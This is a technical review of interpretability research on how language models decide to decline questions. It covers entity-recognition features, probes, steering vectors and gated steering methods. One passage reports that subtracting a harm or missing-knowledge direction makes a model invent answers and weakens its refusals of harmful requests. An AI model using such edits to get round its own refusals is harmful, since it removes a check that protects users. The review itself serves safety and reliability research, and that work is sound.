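Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model. The researchers used a method similar to SAEs to split the model's activations into features. They then drew attribution graphs for individual prompts, which map how strongly each feature raises or lowers others as the model predicts the next word.

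One prompt asked which sport Michael Batkin plays. When the researchers presented it as plain text to continue, without the chat format, the model wrote "Pickleball". In the chat format it apologised and said it could find no sports figure of that name. The graphs suggest the following sequence:

1. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features, so the model starts out inclined to decline.
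2. A name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features. This also seems to happen by default.
3. If the model recognises the name, features specific to that person activate "known answer" and "known entity" features.
4. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers.

When the prompt named Michael Jordan instead of Michael Batkin, the "can't answer" features were weak or inactive, and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing those features for Jordan sometimes made it reply with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

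This mechanism would explain why models hallucinate most convincingly about people whose names they half recognise. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher at Anthropic. Karpathy's name weakly activated several of the "known answer" features that Jordan's name had activated, and these inhibited the "can't answer" features. The model therefore answered, and a famous paper from Karpathy's field was a plausible guess. When the researchers strongly suppressed the "known answer" features, the model declined to name a paper.

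On this account, recognizing a name removes the model's tendency to decline before the model has established that it can recall the fact. Over-abstention could arise in the opposite way, if a name is too obscure to activate the "known answer" features and the model declines even though it could have recalled the answer.

The evidence comes from detailed study of a few prompts, and Anthropic's researchers say they found only part of the mechanism. Their interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have interesting effects. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

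That last result contrasts with the one from Gemma, where adding a single unknown latent made the model abstain almost every time. If models decline by default and recognition switches that default off, strengthening the known latent should greatly reduce abstention, but it did so only slightly in Gemma 2 2B and not at all in Llama. The studies used different models, features and steering strengths, so their results may not contradict each other, but the evidence for the default-to-decline account is much stronger for Claude 3.5 Haiku than for language models in general.

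### A readable signal that the model does not act on

A 2026 experiment tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the 3,369 questions in SelfAware, about a third of which are unanswerable. A probe at layer 15 of 32 separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%, but the model declined only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on the two groups, so always guessing the larger group scores 50%.

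Llama was slightly more likely to decline answerable questions than unanswerable ones. It declined 641 of the 2,337 answerable questions (27%) and 252 of the 1,032 unanswerable ones (24%). The experiment did not test which answers Llama knew, so some of those 641 abstentions may have been appropriate.

The unanswerable questions that Llama answered looked slightly more unanswerable from its activations than those it declined. The experiment measured how far each question's activations lay along the difference in means between answerable and unanswerable questions. The questions Llama answered lay about a third of a standard deviation further toward the unanswerable side.

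The experiment tested one model, Llama, and made no intervention, so it doesn't show whether Llama uses the information the probe detects. It therefore can't establish that Llama knows it can't answer a question and answers anyway. A small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, classified each reply as an abstention or not, and a person checked only 15 of its classifications.

The choice of questions is a bigger problem. SelfAware's unanswerable questions have no definite answer for anyone. They include "Do you like to go to the mountains?" and a question about what a happy life is. A thoughtful reply to the second would count as answering rather than abstaining, yet it can be free of false claims. Llama answered 75.6% of the unanswerable questions, but that figure is therefore not a hallucination rate. The choice of questions may also explain why the model answered the ones that looked most unanswerable, since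 the questions least like trivia are often the easiest to discuss.

### What a successful probe may be reading

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, object to using SelfAware as a test of self-knowledge. The label on the question about mountains is the same for a tiny model, a huge one and a person, so a probe can predict it perfectly from the question's meaning, without any information about the model.

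A probe might separate SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions by style alone. The answerable ones come from existing trivia and question-answering datasets and the unanswerable ones come from elsewhere, so their styles probably differ. The 2026 experiment did not include a simple control for this, which would be to train a classifier on the text alone. If that classifier also reached about 97%, we could learn very little about Llama from the probe's result.

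Seo and colleagues tested whether they could predict from a factual question alone if Llama-3-8B would answer it correctly. They gave each question to a separate text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, which stores very little factual knowledge and had no access to Llama. They then trained a classifier on the encoder's output to make the prediction. The classifier's AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 across six datasets.

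Much of this comes from topic and question type. If a model is good at science and poor at history, a classifier can do well by recognising history questions. Questions with two options are also easier to get right by guessing than open ones. On HotpotQA, leaving out the two-option questions lowered the AUROC of a probe on Llama's own activations from 0.81 to 0.73. ParaRel, the dataset of short factual questions that R-Tuning used, shows the effect of topic:

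| ParaRel questions | Question text only | Probe on Llama's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Same domains in training and test | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| New domains in the test | 0.58 | 0.70 |

The probe improves on the text-only baseline by 0.13 AUROC in new domains but only 0.06 in familiar ones, even though its own AUROC is mediocre in new domains and excellent in familiar ones. Seo and colleagues treat this improvement as a measure of the model's awareness of its own knowledge. The measure is only approximate, because AUROC values don't add up like shares of a total, and Llama's activations may carry clues about the question that the small encoder misses. Still, a probe's AUROC means little without a text-only baseline for comparison.

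Popularity is another simple explanation. Cheang and colleagues tested whether monthly views of a subject's Wikipedia page could identify errors that did not come from a strong association with that subject. On LLaMA-3-8B, page views alone reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.91 for a probe on the activations at the subject's name, so popularity could account for most of the probe's performance.

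Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four Polish language models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters on the names of 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes. A probe separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every model. It separated famous athletes from obscure real ones equally well, so the result doesn't depend on invented names having strange spellings.

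But a probe could also separate obscure names from invented ones, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.91. The models almost certainly had no useful knowledge of either group, so a probe that measured only knowledge should have scored about 0.5. The probe must have detected something about the names themselves, or a faint familiarity with the real ones. This is a reason for caution about studies that use invented names to represent missing knowledge.

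Small differences in wording can affect a probe. Brzezinka's questions about people began with the Polish for "Who is", and those about cities with "What is". Probes trained on people did noticeably worse on cities. When Brzezinka used the same neutral phrase, "What do you know about", for both writers and cities, the AUROC for probes trained on writers and tested on cities rose to at least 0.999. In that case the familiarity signal was general, but the difference in wording had hidden it.

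### Whether one signal covers every kind of question

Signals for different kinds of missing information generalize less well. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Gemma 2 to detect when a passage did not contain the answer to a question. A residual stream probe reached about 0.9 accuracy on new questions from the same dataset, and the best single sparse autoencoder latents reached about 0.8.

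They then tried these detectors on other tasks. Several worked well on equations with an undefined variable, but the latents did badly on yes-or-no questions. In the celebrity test, a prompt mentioned either an actor such as Gerard Butler or an unknown name and asked for the person's age. The residual-stream probe did badly, and only a few of the latents did well. Gemma did have latents that worked for celebrities, but they were not the ones a search on passages had found.

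This fits the view that noticing a gap in a passage and failing to recognise a name are different processes. It also shows how the search for latents limits the result. Ferrando and colleagues required their latents to work on the names of players, films, cities and songs, so their search did not select for latents that detect a missing number in a mathematics problem.

How researchers build a detector also matters. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) compared a trained classifier with a difference in means on four datasets of questions about passages. For the difference in means, they calculated a direction at each layer and token position, then kept the one that most increased the model's probability of replying "unanswerable" when added to the activations.

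The classifier was slightly better on the dataset used to build it. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it detected 87% of unanswerable questions, compared with 84% for the direction. On unseen datasets, the classifier's detection rate dropped by an average of 30.2%, and the direction's by 7.4%. A classifier can use any pattern that separates its training examples, including quirks of one dataset. Choosing a direction by its effect on the model's reply seems to filter out some of those quirks.

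Lavi and colleagues also found that their directions carried over to SelfAware, where questions come without a passage and are unanswerable for reasons such as subjectivity. Some signal of unanswerability therefore seems to be shared between questions whose passage lacks the answer and questions that have no definite answer.

### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

A model can recognise Karpathy without knowing what he wrote. The latents that Ferrando and colleagues found can't reflect this difference, because the researchers searched for them in the activations at the end of the name. A transformer's activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. In "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", the name comes before "was directed by", so the activations at the end of the name would be identical if the sentence were about the film's length. They can indicate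 whether the model knows the film, but not whether it knows the director.

Brzezinka's results show that the gap can be large. All four models separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, but they differed greatly in how accurately they answered questions about the famous ones. For each model, the table gives the number of famous athletes, out of 42, for whom all five sampled answers were correct. The lenient grading accepted omissions and answers cut off by the length limit.

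| Model size | AUROC, famous against invented | All correct, strict grading | All correct, lenient grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.99 | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5 billion | 1.00 | 2 | 16 |
| 7 billion | 0.99 | 10 | 24 |
| 11 billion | 1.00 | 19 | 33 |

The small models typically identified an athlete correctly and then invented achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. A system that answered whenever it recognised the name would have let these errors through. The probes were inconsistent at telling whether an answer about a famous athlete was right. The best reached 0.93 on the largest model, but Brzezinka calls this suggestive at most because the group with errors had only nine athletes.

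The models also almost never used their ability to tell the names apart. In 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes, they declined twice and hedged once. The prompt asked for one sentence saying who the person was and didn't mention that the model could decline, so a better prompt might have led them to decline or hedge more often.

Cheang and colleagues found that errors based on real associations become more common as the subject gets more popular. They divided their questions into three groups by page views. In the least popular group, LLaMA-3-8B got 5% of questions right, and only about 1% of its errors came from a strong association with the subject. In the most popular group, it got 52% right, and about 29% of its errors were of this kind. These errors are the hardest to detect, and page views predicted them no better than chance (AUROC 0.48). A signal based on familiarity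 therefore works better on questions about obscure subjects than on questions about well-known ones, which people are probably more likely to ask.

Confusing recognition of a thing with knowledge of a specific fact about it causes more errors when a model can recall fewer facts about the things it recognises. Suppose a model recognises 100 films and can correctly answer two of six questions about each. If it answers every question, it gives 200 correct answers and 400 wrong ones. A perfect detector of familiar films would remove none of these errors, because all the films are familiar. Removing them requires a signal that depends on the fact requested.

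Ferrando and colleagues looked for such a signal in Gemma 2B, an older chat model. They read the activations at the end of each question, after both the name and the requested fact, and compared questions the model then answered correctly with those it got wrong. The best latent across entity types separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.73. On ordinary web text, this latent was most active in statements about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". This suggests that the model connects its own uncertainty with the general idea of something being unknown. The signal is much weaker than the one for recognising a name. If the latent's activations for correct and wrong answers formed two bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that caught half of the wrong answers would also reject about 19% of the correct ones.

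## Steering a model toward abstention

Ferrando and colleagues steered Gemma to decline nearly every question about unknown entities. It is much harder to make a model decline those questions and still answer the ones it can.

### Building the vector

Itai and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B for three causes of declining: an ambiguous question, missing knowledge and a harmful request. Their procedure is typical of the field:

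1. They wrote 64 pairs of questions for each cause. The model should decline one question in each pair and answer the other.
2. At every layer, they recorded the activation at the last token of each question and took the difference in means. They scaled each difference to a length of 1, so that a given strength means the same for every cause and layer.
3. They added and subtracted the direction at every layer, at strengths of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. A strength of 16 changed abstention most without much damage. At 32, more than 10% of replies broke down in some settings, for example by repeating the same token.
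4. They ran the steered model on 128 new pairs per cause and counted how often it declined each kind of question.

Like a probe, a difference in means picks up style and topic if the two sets of questions come from different datasets. Itai and colleagues therefore had a large model, Kimi-K3, rewrite each question so that only the decisive phrase changed. For missing knowledge, it replaced a real name with an invented one. For ambiguity, it removed a detail, such as the year in a question about the 2006 film *Casino Royale*. For harm, it changed a tutorial on picking a front-door lock into one on planning a week's meals. Directions built from unrelated datasets had consistently smaller effects.

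Steering worked best in the middle layers. Adding a direction there made the model decline ambiguous questions and questions about invented things more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The model already refused every harmful request, so adding the harm direction could not raise the refusal rate. Random vectors of the same length had no clear effect.

Over-abstention also rose for all three causes. The grader recorded only whether a reply was an abstention, so the results don't show how many correct answers the model lost. The test questions came from the same rewriting procedure as the pairs, which makes this a favourable test.

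Steering changes the model's written reasoning as well as its final reply. Itai and colleagues asked Qwen when the Eco Tough-Guys last had a no-hitter, and it reasoned that no such baseball team existed and declined to answer. After they subtracted the missing-knowledge direction, Qwen placed the team in a league in its reasoning and answered "June 15th, 2023".

### Overlap between kinds of declining

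The three directions are not independent. Steering along the missing-knowledge or harm direction affected all three kinds of declining. For example, Qwen without steering reasoned that it could not recall Susie Trenton, a fictional character, in the film *When We First Met*, but subtracting the harm direction made it invent an actress who played her. Steering along the ambiguity direction affected declining due to missing knowledge but left refusals of harmful requests almost unchanged.

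Itai and colleagues compared the most effective direction for each cause and found cosine similarities of 0.19 between missing knowledge and harm, 0.16 between missing knowledge and ambiguity, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harm. These similarities are small but larger than those between random vectors of this size, which are typically within about 0.02 of zero. With a similarity of 0.19, a push of strength 16 along the harm direction also moves the activations by about 3 along the missing-knowledge direction. That could account for part of the cross-effect, since strengths of 2 and 4 already had some effect. A developer who subtracts a direction to reduce over-abstention may therefore also weaken the model's refusals of harmful requests.

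Itai and colleagues report that Joad and colleagues (2026) found distinct directions for several kinds of declining, including refusals of hate speech and replies to underspecified requests. Steering along any of them gave a similar trade-off between wanted and unwanted declining.

A single direction may not control every kind of refusal. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) compares refusals of harmful requests with what it calls general refusal, where an instruction tells the model to decline everything. One model given this instruction declined to explain the difference between nuclear fission and fusion. For harmful requests, one direction was enough to produce refusals when added and suppress them when removed, but even five directions were not enough for general refusal. After the researchers removed all five, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct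 kept declining and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's replies became less coherent.

General refusal in this sense comes from an instruction, so the result may not hold for a model that declines because it lacks a fact. But it does show that replies with nearly the same wording can depend on different activations.

### Why one vector moves every question

Suppose each question has a score along a direction, and the model declines whenever the score is above 3. Known questions average 0 and unknown ones average 2, and both groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Steering adds the same amount to every score:

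| Added to every score | Known questions declined | Unknown questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 16% |
| 1 | 2% | 50% |
| 2 (the full difference in means) | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 84% | 99.9% |

Adding 2 to every score has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 3 to 1. The order of the questions stays the same, so steering only changes how many the model declines, starting with those it was already closest to declining. If the threshold was too high to begin with, a small amount of steering can prevent many wrong answers while losing few correct ones. A large amount makes the model decline nearly everything.

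Real models behave less regularly than the table because later layers can respond to steering in complicated ways, but measurements by Lavi and colleagues show much the same pattern. They steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT on questions about passages, half of which lacked the answer. At a strength of −2, the models declined 19.4% of the unanswerable questions and 2.0% of the answerable ones. At 2, they declined 96.8% and 95.2%, so the strongest push toward abstention almost erased the distinction that the direction was supposed to capture.

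Kumaran and colleagues found something similar when they steered Gemma 3 27B on multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. Steering changed how often the model abstained mainly by shifting its confidence between that option and the other options. It hardly changed how the model turned confidence into a choice.

A fixed vector doesn't affect all wrong answers equally, though. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) asked three models 4,000 PopQA questions, with a prompt that allowed "I don't know". They sampled five more answers to each question. If none of the six answers was correct, they called the error confident when at least four of the five samples repeated the original answer, and uncertain when at most two did. They steered the models on every question with the difference in mean activations between questions with no correct answer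 among the six and questions with at least one.

| Model | Rise in abstention on uncertain errors | Rise in abstention on confident errors | Correct answers lost | Correct answers given up per wrong answer removed | The same, declining at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44 points | 5 points | 63 of 845 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30 points | 4 points | 14 of 472 | 0.35 | 2.3 |
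| Gemma-3-12B-it | 18 points | 2 points | 5 of 644 | 0.07 | 0.7 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published figures and count only these two groups of errors. Steering had little downside for Gemma, but it was also weak and left most of the errors in place. Of the 904 errors, 576 were confident, and steering removed only about 2% of those.

A lower threshold should have this effect, because an uncertain answer scores only slightly higher than "I don't know" and a modest shift is enough to reverse their order. Random vectors with the same side effect on unrelated text also raised abstention on uncertain errors, by 7 points in Llama, 9 in Qwen and 1 in Gemma.

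The direction may also reflect declining more than ignorance. The models had already declined 57% to 78% of the questions, so abstentions made up 68% to 92% of the examples without a correct answer. The difference in means therefore mostly separates questions the model would decline from questions it would answer correctly.

### Using the direction as a detector

Lavi and colleagues used steering mainly to choose among differences in means from many layers and token positions. Their prompt told the model to reply "unanswerable" if the passage lacked the answer, and both models begin that word with the token "un". They added each candidate direction in turn and scored it by the average of

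log(probability of "un") − log(probability of every other token combined)

and kept the direction with the highest score. To classify a new question, they measured how far its activation lay along that direction and compared the result with a threshold. The activations stay as they are, so answerable questions are not pushed toward abstention.

The highest-scoring direction was a good detector of unanswerable questions, although the scoring rule also favors directions that raise abstention on answerable ones. The table shows macro-average F1, which balances missed questions against false alarms for both kinds of question, averaged over the four datasets. Each detector was built and tested on a single one of these datasets.

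| Model | Prompt that allows "unanswerable" | Chosen direction | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 72 | 84 | 87 |
| Gemma-3-12B-IT | 76 | 82 | 88 |

The direction's advantage on unfamiliar datasets depends partly on resetting the threshold. A direction built for Llama from MuSiQue detected only 18.5% of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The signal had still carried over, and the same direction detected 78.1% with a threshold fitted to SQuAD. A developer therefore needs some labelled questions from the new setting, as with Moon's corrected P(True) ratings.

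The directions did worse on questions with false premises. On CREPE, a set of such questions from online forums, their F1 scores were only 59 to 62 even with a new threshold, compared with 71 to 79 on SelfAware.

Lavi and colleagues read 100 questions that the direction had apparently misclassified. They found that 26 were mislabeled in the datasets and attributed 53 to the direction itself.

### Steering only some questions

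The obvious remedy for over-abstention is to steer only when something suggests that the model should decline. In earlier work on safety, *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) amplified one latent to make a model refuse unsafe prompts. Amplifying it on every prompt raised refusals of unsafe prompts from 58% to 96%, but also raised refusals of safe ones from 6% to 68% and cut accuracy on MMLU from 69% to 36%. With amplification only on prompts classified as unsafe, the model refused 86% of unsafe prompts and 9% of safe ones, and its MMLU accuracy was 66%.

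A model's ignorance is harder to detect than an unsafe prompt. A gate also can't help much if it only uses information the model's decision already depends on. In the example with bell curves, a gate that steers harder on questions with higher scores doesn't change the order in which the model declines them. To help the model better select which questions to decline, a gate has to use information that would otherwise have too little influence on the reply.

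Sadeghi and Becker tested two gates, one based on a probe of the activations at the end of the prompt and the other on the entropy of the first answer token, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible words. Each gate allowed steering only on questions that scored higher than roughly 90% of correctly answered questions. Each cell in the table gives the share of correct answers lost and the rise in abstention on uncertain errors, both in percentage points.

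| Model | No gate | Probe gate | Entropy gate | No gate, weakened to the probe gate's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7.5 / 44 | 2.5 / 29 | 3.4 / 40 | 2.5 / 25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.0 / 30 | 0.8 / 25 | 1.3 / 23 | 0.8 / 12 |
| Gemma-3-12B-it | 0.8 / 18 | 0.6 / 17 | 0.6 / 18 | 0.6 / 15 |

The last column matters most, because any gate loses fewer correct answers just by steering less. At the same rate of lost correct answers, the probe gate caught more uncertain errors in all three models, and about twice as many in Qwen. However, the counts of lost answers are small. The probe gate lost four in Qwen and four in Gemma.

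The entropy gate did about as well overall, although it needs only the model's output probabilities. Instead of steering, a developer could use software to withhold the flagged answers. In Llama, the entropy gate flagged 78% of uncertain errors, 22% of confident ones and about 10% of correct answers. Withholding all of these would lose about 0.43 correct answers for each uncertain or confident error removed. Steering the flagged questions lost between 0.34 and 0.40, but removed fewer than half as many errors. In the other two models, steering had a clearer advantage on this ratio but removed a far smaller share of the errors that withholding would have caught. A stricter entropy threshold would also have reduced the number of correct answers withheld per error removed, so these figures don't establish that steering adds anything to a filter.

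### Adjusting the strength

A gate can also set how hard to push. Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, introduced MERA (mechanistic error reduction with abstention), which tries to correct the model's answer. It uses a probe that predicts the chance of an error from the activations. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) gives the rule as finding the shortest vector *v* for which

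predicted error(*h* + *v*) ≤ *α*

where *h* is the activation and *α* is the highest acceptable predicted error. If the prediction is already below *α*, the shortest vector is zero and the activation stays as it was.

For a linear probe, the vector is easy to calculate because the predicted error depends only on the probe's weighted total, and a total of 0 means a predicted error of 50%. If *α* is 50% and the predicted error is 80%, the total is 1.39, so MERA moves the activation against the probe's direction just far enough to lower the total to 0. If the predicted error is 60%, MERA lowers the total by 0.41, and if it is 45%, MERA leaves the activation unchanged.

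The "abstention" in MERA's name means that the method doesn't steer the model when it can't make a confident correction. The user then still gets the model's ordinary answer, even though these questions may be the ones the model ought to decline. MERA's results therefore provide little evidence of how well steering teaches a model to say "I don't know".

Steering along a probe's direction can also lower the error the probe predicts while changing the model's answer less than expected. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions for truthfulness when their side effects on unrelated text were equal. The direction that best detected true answers shifted the model's preference toward the true answer only 21% to 64% as much as the difference in means did. Hedström and colleagues nevertheless report that MERA reduced errors across several datasets and model families without worsening performance. *In-Distribution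 Steering* (2025) describes MERA as designed mainly for supervised tasks and not directly addressing open-ended text.

Another approach changes how certain an answer sounds. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, found that a single direction controls how much uncertainty a model expresses in words. This verbal uncertainty was only moderately correlated with semantic uncertainty, which is high when repeated answers to one question differ in meaning. A model can therefore sound sure while its answers vary. The mismatch between the two kinds of uncertainty predicted hallucinations better than semantic uncertainty alone.

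Ji and colleagues reduced confident hallucinations on short answers by about 30% on average by intervening on the direction. This is a relative reduction, equivalent to a drop from 40% to 28%. Part of such a reduction can come from answers that are still false but now express doubt.

### Dr. No against simple thresholds

The most detailed test of gated steering for abstention is Dr. No, by Hasanov and colleagues. They tested it on LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B, a 2024 model that answers questions about images, and on Qwen3.5-2B. The method has four steps:

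1. It runs the model on answerable and unanswerable questions and keeps the cases that the model handled correctly. For images, the unanswerable questions included some paired with the wrong picture and some with the right answer missing from the options.
2. It finds the sparse autoencoder latents that are most active when the model abstains, and those most active when it answers. The final version uses three of each.
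3. It scales each latent's direction to a length of 1, adds the three for abstention and subtracts the three for answering.
4. It multiplies the resulting vector by a strength and a gate, then adds it at every token of the prompt. It doesn't steer the tokens that the model writes.

The gate depends on *u*, the average activity of the abstention latents at the last token of the prompt:

gate = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*u* − *τ*)/*T*))

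Here *τ* is halfway between the average *u* for answering and the average for abstaining, and *T* is a quarter of the distance between them. A typical answerable question therefore lies 2*T* below *τ* and gets 12% of the full push, while a typical unanswerable one gets 88%. The gated version did better on the validation questions in every setting.

UNK-VQA contains multiple-choice questions about images, with "Unanswerable" as one of the four options. The maths results are averages over three sets of problems. The last two columns are calculated from the accuracies, assuming equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions.

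| Test | Method | Correct on answerable questions | Declined unanswerable questions | Correct answers lost per extra unanswerable question declined | The same, declining at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNK-VQA (LLaVA) | No steering | 37.5% | 33.2% | – | – |
| | Abstention prompt | 6.1% | 93.8% | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| | Best uncertainty threshold | 30.4% | 48.5% | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| | Dense steering | 33.1% | 45.2% | 0.37 | 0.56 |
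| | Dr. No | 31.5% | 50.3% | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Text maths (Qwen) | No steering | 71.3% | 71.0% | – | – |
| | Abstention prompt | 67.5% | 82.4% | 0.33 | 2.5 |
| | Best uncertainty threshold | 68.9% | 84.9% | 0.17 | 2.5 |
| | Dr. No | 69.2% | 88.2% | 0.12 | 2.5 |

Dr. No has the best ratio on both tests. On UNK-VQA, the prompt made LLaVA decline almost every question and was barely more selective than chance. Steering with randomly chosen latents gave about the same score as no steering, so the choice of direction matters.

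Dr. No beats simpler methods by small margins. The best uncertainty threshold on UNK-VQA was P(True), the model's own rating of its answer. Dr. No beat it by 1.1 points of accuracy on answerable questions and 1.8 on unanswerable ones. Hasanov and colleagues combine the two accuracies into a harmonic mean, on which Dr. No scored 38.7 (95% interval 38.0 to 39.5) and P(True) scored 37.3 (36.9 to 38.8). The intervals overlap, but overlap alone doesn't rule out a real difference, because both methods were tested on the same questions.

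Dense steering, which applies the same recipe to raw activations without a sparse autoencoder, scored 38.2. The latents therefore added half a point.

The simplest alternative is to add a constant to the model's score for the "Unanswerable" option just before it chooses. With a constant of 2, LLaVA got 29.4% of answerable questions right and declined 53.8% of unanswerable ones, for a harmonic mean of 38.0. The results were needed to identify 2 as the best constant, and the main comparison used 1, which scored 36.3. Still, adding a constant can achieve most of Dr. No's gain over the unsteered model without changing the activations.

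Rewording the abstention option may have as much effect as steering. When the option read "The image does not provide enough information", the unsteered model got 32.9% of answerable questions right and declined 46.1% of unanswerable ones. Steering with Dr. No changed these figures to 25.6% and 63.0%. The paper reports that steering raised the harmonic mean of the two from 34.8 to 38.4, but the mean calculated from the printed accuracies falls from 38.4 to 36.4. Either the accuracies are misprinted or steering lowered the mean.

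Simple thresholds did better than Dr. No on a second image test, MM-UPD. The test pairs each answerable question with an unanswerable version, and a model gets credit only if it answers the first and declines the second. A threshold on the probability of the model's answer averaged 48.1%, compared with 44.4% for Dr. No. Dr. No led when the question didn't fit the image, with 57.6% against 54.9% for the best threshold, but was far behind when the correct option was missing, with 30.2% against 41.3%. When the option is missing, the image and question are fine, and the model has to detect that none of the options matches its answer.

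The maths results are stronger. Dr. No declined 3.3 percentage points more of the unanswerable problems than the best threshold did, without losing more correct answers. Its latents came from altered maths problems, which gave it an advantage, but Hasanov and colleagues also tuned the thresholds on those problems. Their figures show Dr. No with the best harmonic mean on two of the three sets, although they claim it for all three. On the third, UMWP, Dr. No scored 77.1, while four uncertainty thresholds scored between 77.2 and 78.4.

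On MuSiQue, Dr. No raised abstention on unanswerable questions from 83.3% to 85.7%. But the harmonic mean of abstention and accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61.1 to 59.9, which implies that accuracy dropped from 48.3% to about 46%. None of the uncertainty thresholds beat the unsteered model either. Hasanov and colleagues suggest that this is because their gate reads the activations only once, at the end of the prompt. A contradiction in a maths problem may already be detectable then, but the missing fact in MuSiQue may become apparent only after the model has started to connect the paragraphs, by which time Dr. No has stopped steering.

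## Whether steering acts through the model's own signal of not knowing

Steering can make a model decline more questions without acting through whatever normally makes it decline them. A large enough push might make "I don't know" the most likely reply to any question, including those the model can answer. If steering strengthens a signal the model already relies on, developers should be able to make abstention more selective by using a cleaner version of that signal. But if steering bypasses the signal, a better detector of ignorance won't necessarily give a better steering direction.

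### Four claims about a signal

Che and Li distinguish four claims that researchers often treat as one. The table applies them to the unknown-entity latent that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B.

| Claim | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The latent is more active on names the model doesn't know | Compare its values on new known and unknown names |
| Control | Pushing the latent changes how often the model abstains | Steering |
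| Sufficiency | The latent's ordinary values are enough to produce abstention | Installation |
| Use | The model's own abstentions depend on the latent | Removal and rescue |

The last three tests in the table use pairs of questions, such as who directed a film the model knows and who directed one it doesn't:

1. *Installation* copies the latent's value from the unknown film's prompt into the known film's prompt. If that value is enough to cause abstention, the model should now decline.
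2. *Removal* copies the value the other way. If the model depends on the latent, it should now answer the question about the unknown film.
3. *Rescue* first edits an earlier layer so that the unknown film looks more like a known one, which lowers both the latent and the abstention rate. It then restores the latent's original value while leaving the earlier edit in place. If abstention returns, the earlier edit was acting through the latent.

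Che and Li report installation and removal as fractions of the natural gap. If a model declines 30% of questions about known entities and 60% about unknown ones, the gap is 30 points. An installation that raises the rate for known entities to 45% transfers 0.5 of the gap, and a removal that lowers the rate for unknown entities to 54% eliminates 0.2 of it. For rescue, they report how much of the earlier edit's effect is reversed by restoring the value, as a fraction of that effect.

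Their measure of use is the larger of the removal and rescue fractions, because either test can miss a signal that the model uses. Removing a signal has no effect if a second signal is enough to make the model abstain, and restoring a signal doesn't bring abstention back if the model also needs a second one that is still missing.

### The latent inside and outside its natural range

The results supported the first two claims. On 800 held-out entities, the known-entity latent separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.87, and the unknown-entity latent did so with an AUROC of 0.75. Che and Li then repeated the published steering on 400 questions, using the unknown-entity latent at the lower end of the original range of strengths. Abstention rose from 33% to 79%, with similar increases for players, films, cities and songs.

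On another 400 questions, they tried two values for the latent, setting it only at the last token of the entity's name. One value was near the top of the latent's natural range, and the other was the value that the published steering produces.

| Questions | Tokens edited | Latent's value at the name | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 400 | None | Natural | 33.0% |
| | From the name to the end of the prompt | About 118 | 79.0% |
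| Second 400 | None | Natural (median 4.8, maximum 31.7) | 37.0% |
| | End of the name only | 15.5 | 38.5% |
| | End of the name only | About 118 | 49.0% |

The natural value added 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2. The extreme value, nearly four times the highest seen without editing, added 12 points. The two edits also differ in size, since moving the latent from its median to 15.5 takes a push of about 38 along its direction, compared with 400 in the published steering.

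Even the extreme value produced only about a quarter as much of an increase as full steering, which also edits the tokens after the name. Most of the published effect therefore seems to come from editing those later tokens, although Ferrando and colleagues selected the latent for its values at the end of the name.

Copying the latents' natural values between matched prompts also had little effect. Gemma declined 30% of 148 questions about known entities and 58% of 148 matched questions about unknown ones. Installing the unknown-entity latent's value transferred 0.12 of that gap, and removing it eliminated 0.07. For the known-entity latent, the fractions were 0.05 and 0.20. None of the four effects was clearly different from zero. But the sample was small, and the interval for the 0.12 runs from −0.10 to 0.34, so the unknown-entity latent could still account for about a third of the gap.

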